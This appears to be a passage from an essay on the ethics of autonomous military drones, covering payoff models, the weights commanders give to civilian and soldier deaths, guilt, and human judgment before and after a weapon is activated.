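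The payoffs in these models leave out much of what happened in the drone strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, and writes that they were running for shelter. In the earlier strike example, the attack would be a single wrong strike with a payoff of −60, and the payoff would be the same if only one of them had died.

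The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a trade-off still make one. A commander who always uses the drone with approval against rocket batteries accepts ten soldiers' deaths to spare eight civilians, which suggests that a civilian counts at least 1.25 times as much as a soldier. The same commander declines to order a raid, accepting seven more civilian deaths to spare 20 soldiers, which suggests a weight of no more than about 2.9. Leaving these weights unstated makes the commander's priorities harder to challenge and doesn't change who dies.

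Schwarz could answer that the calculation assumes the weights it is meant to reveal. The commander may have been following a rule that a person must decide, or may have been torn between duties that can't be measured on a common scale. The inferred weights would then describe the choices without explaining them. Her objection is also partly about how numbers affect the people who use them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Köbis and his colleagues found that people were more honest when they had to give a program explicit instructions, which suggests that explicit terms can make people take responsibility for a decision. But Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, warn that an illusion of precision and neutrality in AI can mask moral disengagement.

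How a commander uses the numbers probably matters more than whether they exist. A commander who compares two policies before a war, with the assumptions in view, may find that one would kill twice as many people. During an attack, a score of 91% on a screen can make the decision seem already made. Filler calls this use of a score a "moral car wash", because leaders come to experience a killing as technically authorised and no longer as theirs. In the checking game, this corresponds to a smaller loss for the operator from a wrong strike, which makes careful checking less likely.

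### When refusing the machine may be wrong

Filler argues that a commander still bears guilt if he chooses a familiar human process over a more precise weapon that is available and can foresee that more civilians will die as a result. Filler does not conclude that commanders should avoid AI, and he describes both delegating and declining to delegate as forms of "dirty hands", an old idea in political ethics that a leader may have to do something justified and still bear guilt for it.

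But he also writes that no one can ethically use a weapon they don't understand, and that a simpler weapon may be better than an advanced but inscrutable one. The two claims conflict when the more precise weapon is also less proven. Suppose human crews hit civilians in 5 of every 100 strikes. Trials of a new weapon found a rate of 3, but if the trials were misleading, the true rate is 15. The new weapon is expected to hit civilians less often only if the chance that the trials were misleading is below one in six. A commander who puts that chance at one in ten has a reason to use the weapon, while one who puts it at one in four has a reason to refuse. Refusing forever would be harder to defend, because more realistic trials, or limited use far from civilians, could show whether the first trials were misleading.

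Filler thinks a commander should still feel guilt after choosing the best available option, but a payoff model does not represent that guilt or anything still owed to the people killed. A modeller could subtract guilt from the commander's payoff, but then any device that made killing feel cleaner would raise that payoff. For Filler, the discomfort is part of taking responsibility, so removing it would be a loss even if every decision stayed the same.

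### Human judgment before and after activation

In his 2026 monograph, Deveraux argues that American policy pays too much attention to the moment of attack. He thinks a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He wants policy to state exactly what a commander must do before activation. He also wants it to count staff planning as appropriate human judgment if the attack is lawful and the army has trained and certified the staff on the weapon.

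If the loop includes design, every weapon is under human control because a human built it, and calling a weapon "under human control" no longer distinguishes a careful launch from a reckless one. The restrictions have to make that distinction instead. Deveraux proposes a checklist covering flight paths, the area in which the weapon may attack, how long it may operate without human contact and which targets it may engage at each stage of an operation.

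Limits on time and area matter because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. If there is a 1% chance each minute that a civilian vehicle enters the search area, the chance that at least one has entered is about 18% after twenty minutes and 45% after an hour. According to Deveraux, the Pentagon successfully tested an autonomous munition but did not field it, because its leaders feared that the risk of hitting the wrong target would grow with the search area and the length of the mission. The right time limit therefore depends on how busy the area is, and no single limit would suit every mission, since a town needs a shorter one than a desert.

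Target restrictions can also protect civilians, though they won't satisfy every moral view. Deveraux considers allowing attacks only on easily recognised equipment such as air defences and tracked vehicles. He thinks this would meet the most pressing international concerns but make the weapons less useful. But tanks have crews, so the machine would still be choosing whom to kill, and Asaro's objection would remain unless a person had judged an attack on those particular tanks.

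The choice between weights and limits affects how certain a weapon must be before it attacks. Deveraux argues that commanders need less certainty about a target when the enemy is overrunning their position than when they plan an attack near civilians. This follows from the earlier threshold, *L*/(*B* + *L*), which was about 86% when the benefit of a correct hit, *B*, was 10 and the loss from a wrong one, *L*, was 60. If a correct hit would also save the defenders, raising *B* to 60, the threshold falls to 50%. Someone who regards civilians' safety as a limit would keep the higher threshold, because the danger to the soldiers does not make the people nearby any more liable to attack. Policymakers should settle which threshold applies beforehand, since soldiers about to be overrun are poor judges of it.

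Rules for the period after activation remain useful even when planning is careful. Filler calls the hope of stopping a weapon in mid-flight a fantasy and, like Deveraux, puts most of the commander's control before launch. That is reasonable for a missile that strikes within seconds, but less reasonable for a swarm that attacks over half an hour, when a recall can still stop a mistake that all the drones share, as in the tractor example. Whether a weapon can be recalled should therefore depend on how long it operates and how many targets it can attack, not only on how well its commander prepared.

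Recall fails when the enemy jams the link, so the rules must also cover what the weapon does without contact. According to Deveraux, American policy requires a weapon that cannot complete its mission within its limits to obtain new instructions, or else return or destroy itself. He notes that this burdens units with poor communications. The requirement gives some protection against an enemy who cuts the link to deceive the machine, and whether it is worth the burden depends on how likely civilians are to be nearby.

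Deveraux wants a formal investigation after a strike goes wrong, and perhaps a shared database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation. Filler cautions that a record of how the software reached its output is not the same as a person who answers for the result. The record would be more useful if, before the launch, the commander wrote down how certain the weapon needed to be, how much civilian harm was expected and why that harm was accepted. Investigators could then compare the outcome with a named person's judgment, and a commander who found the figures hard to write down would have a reason to reconsider the attack.
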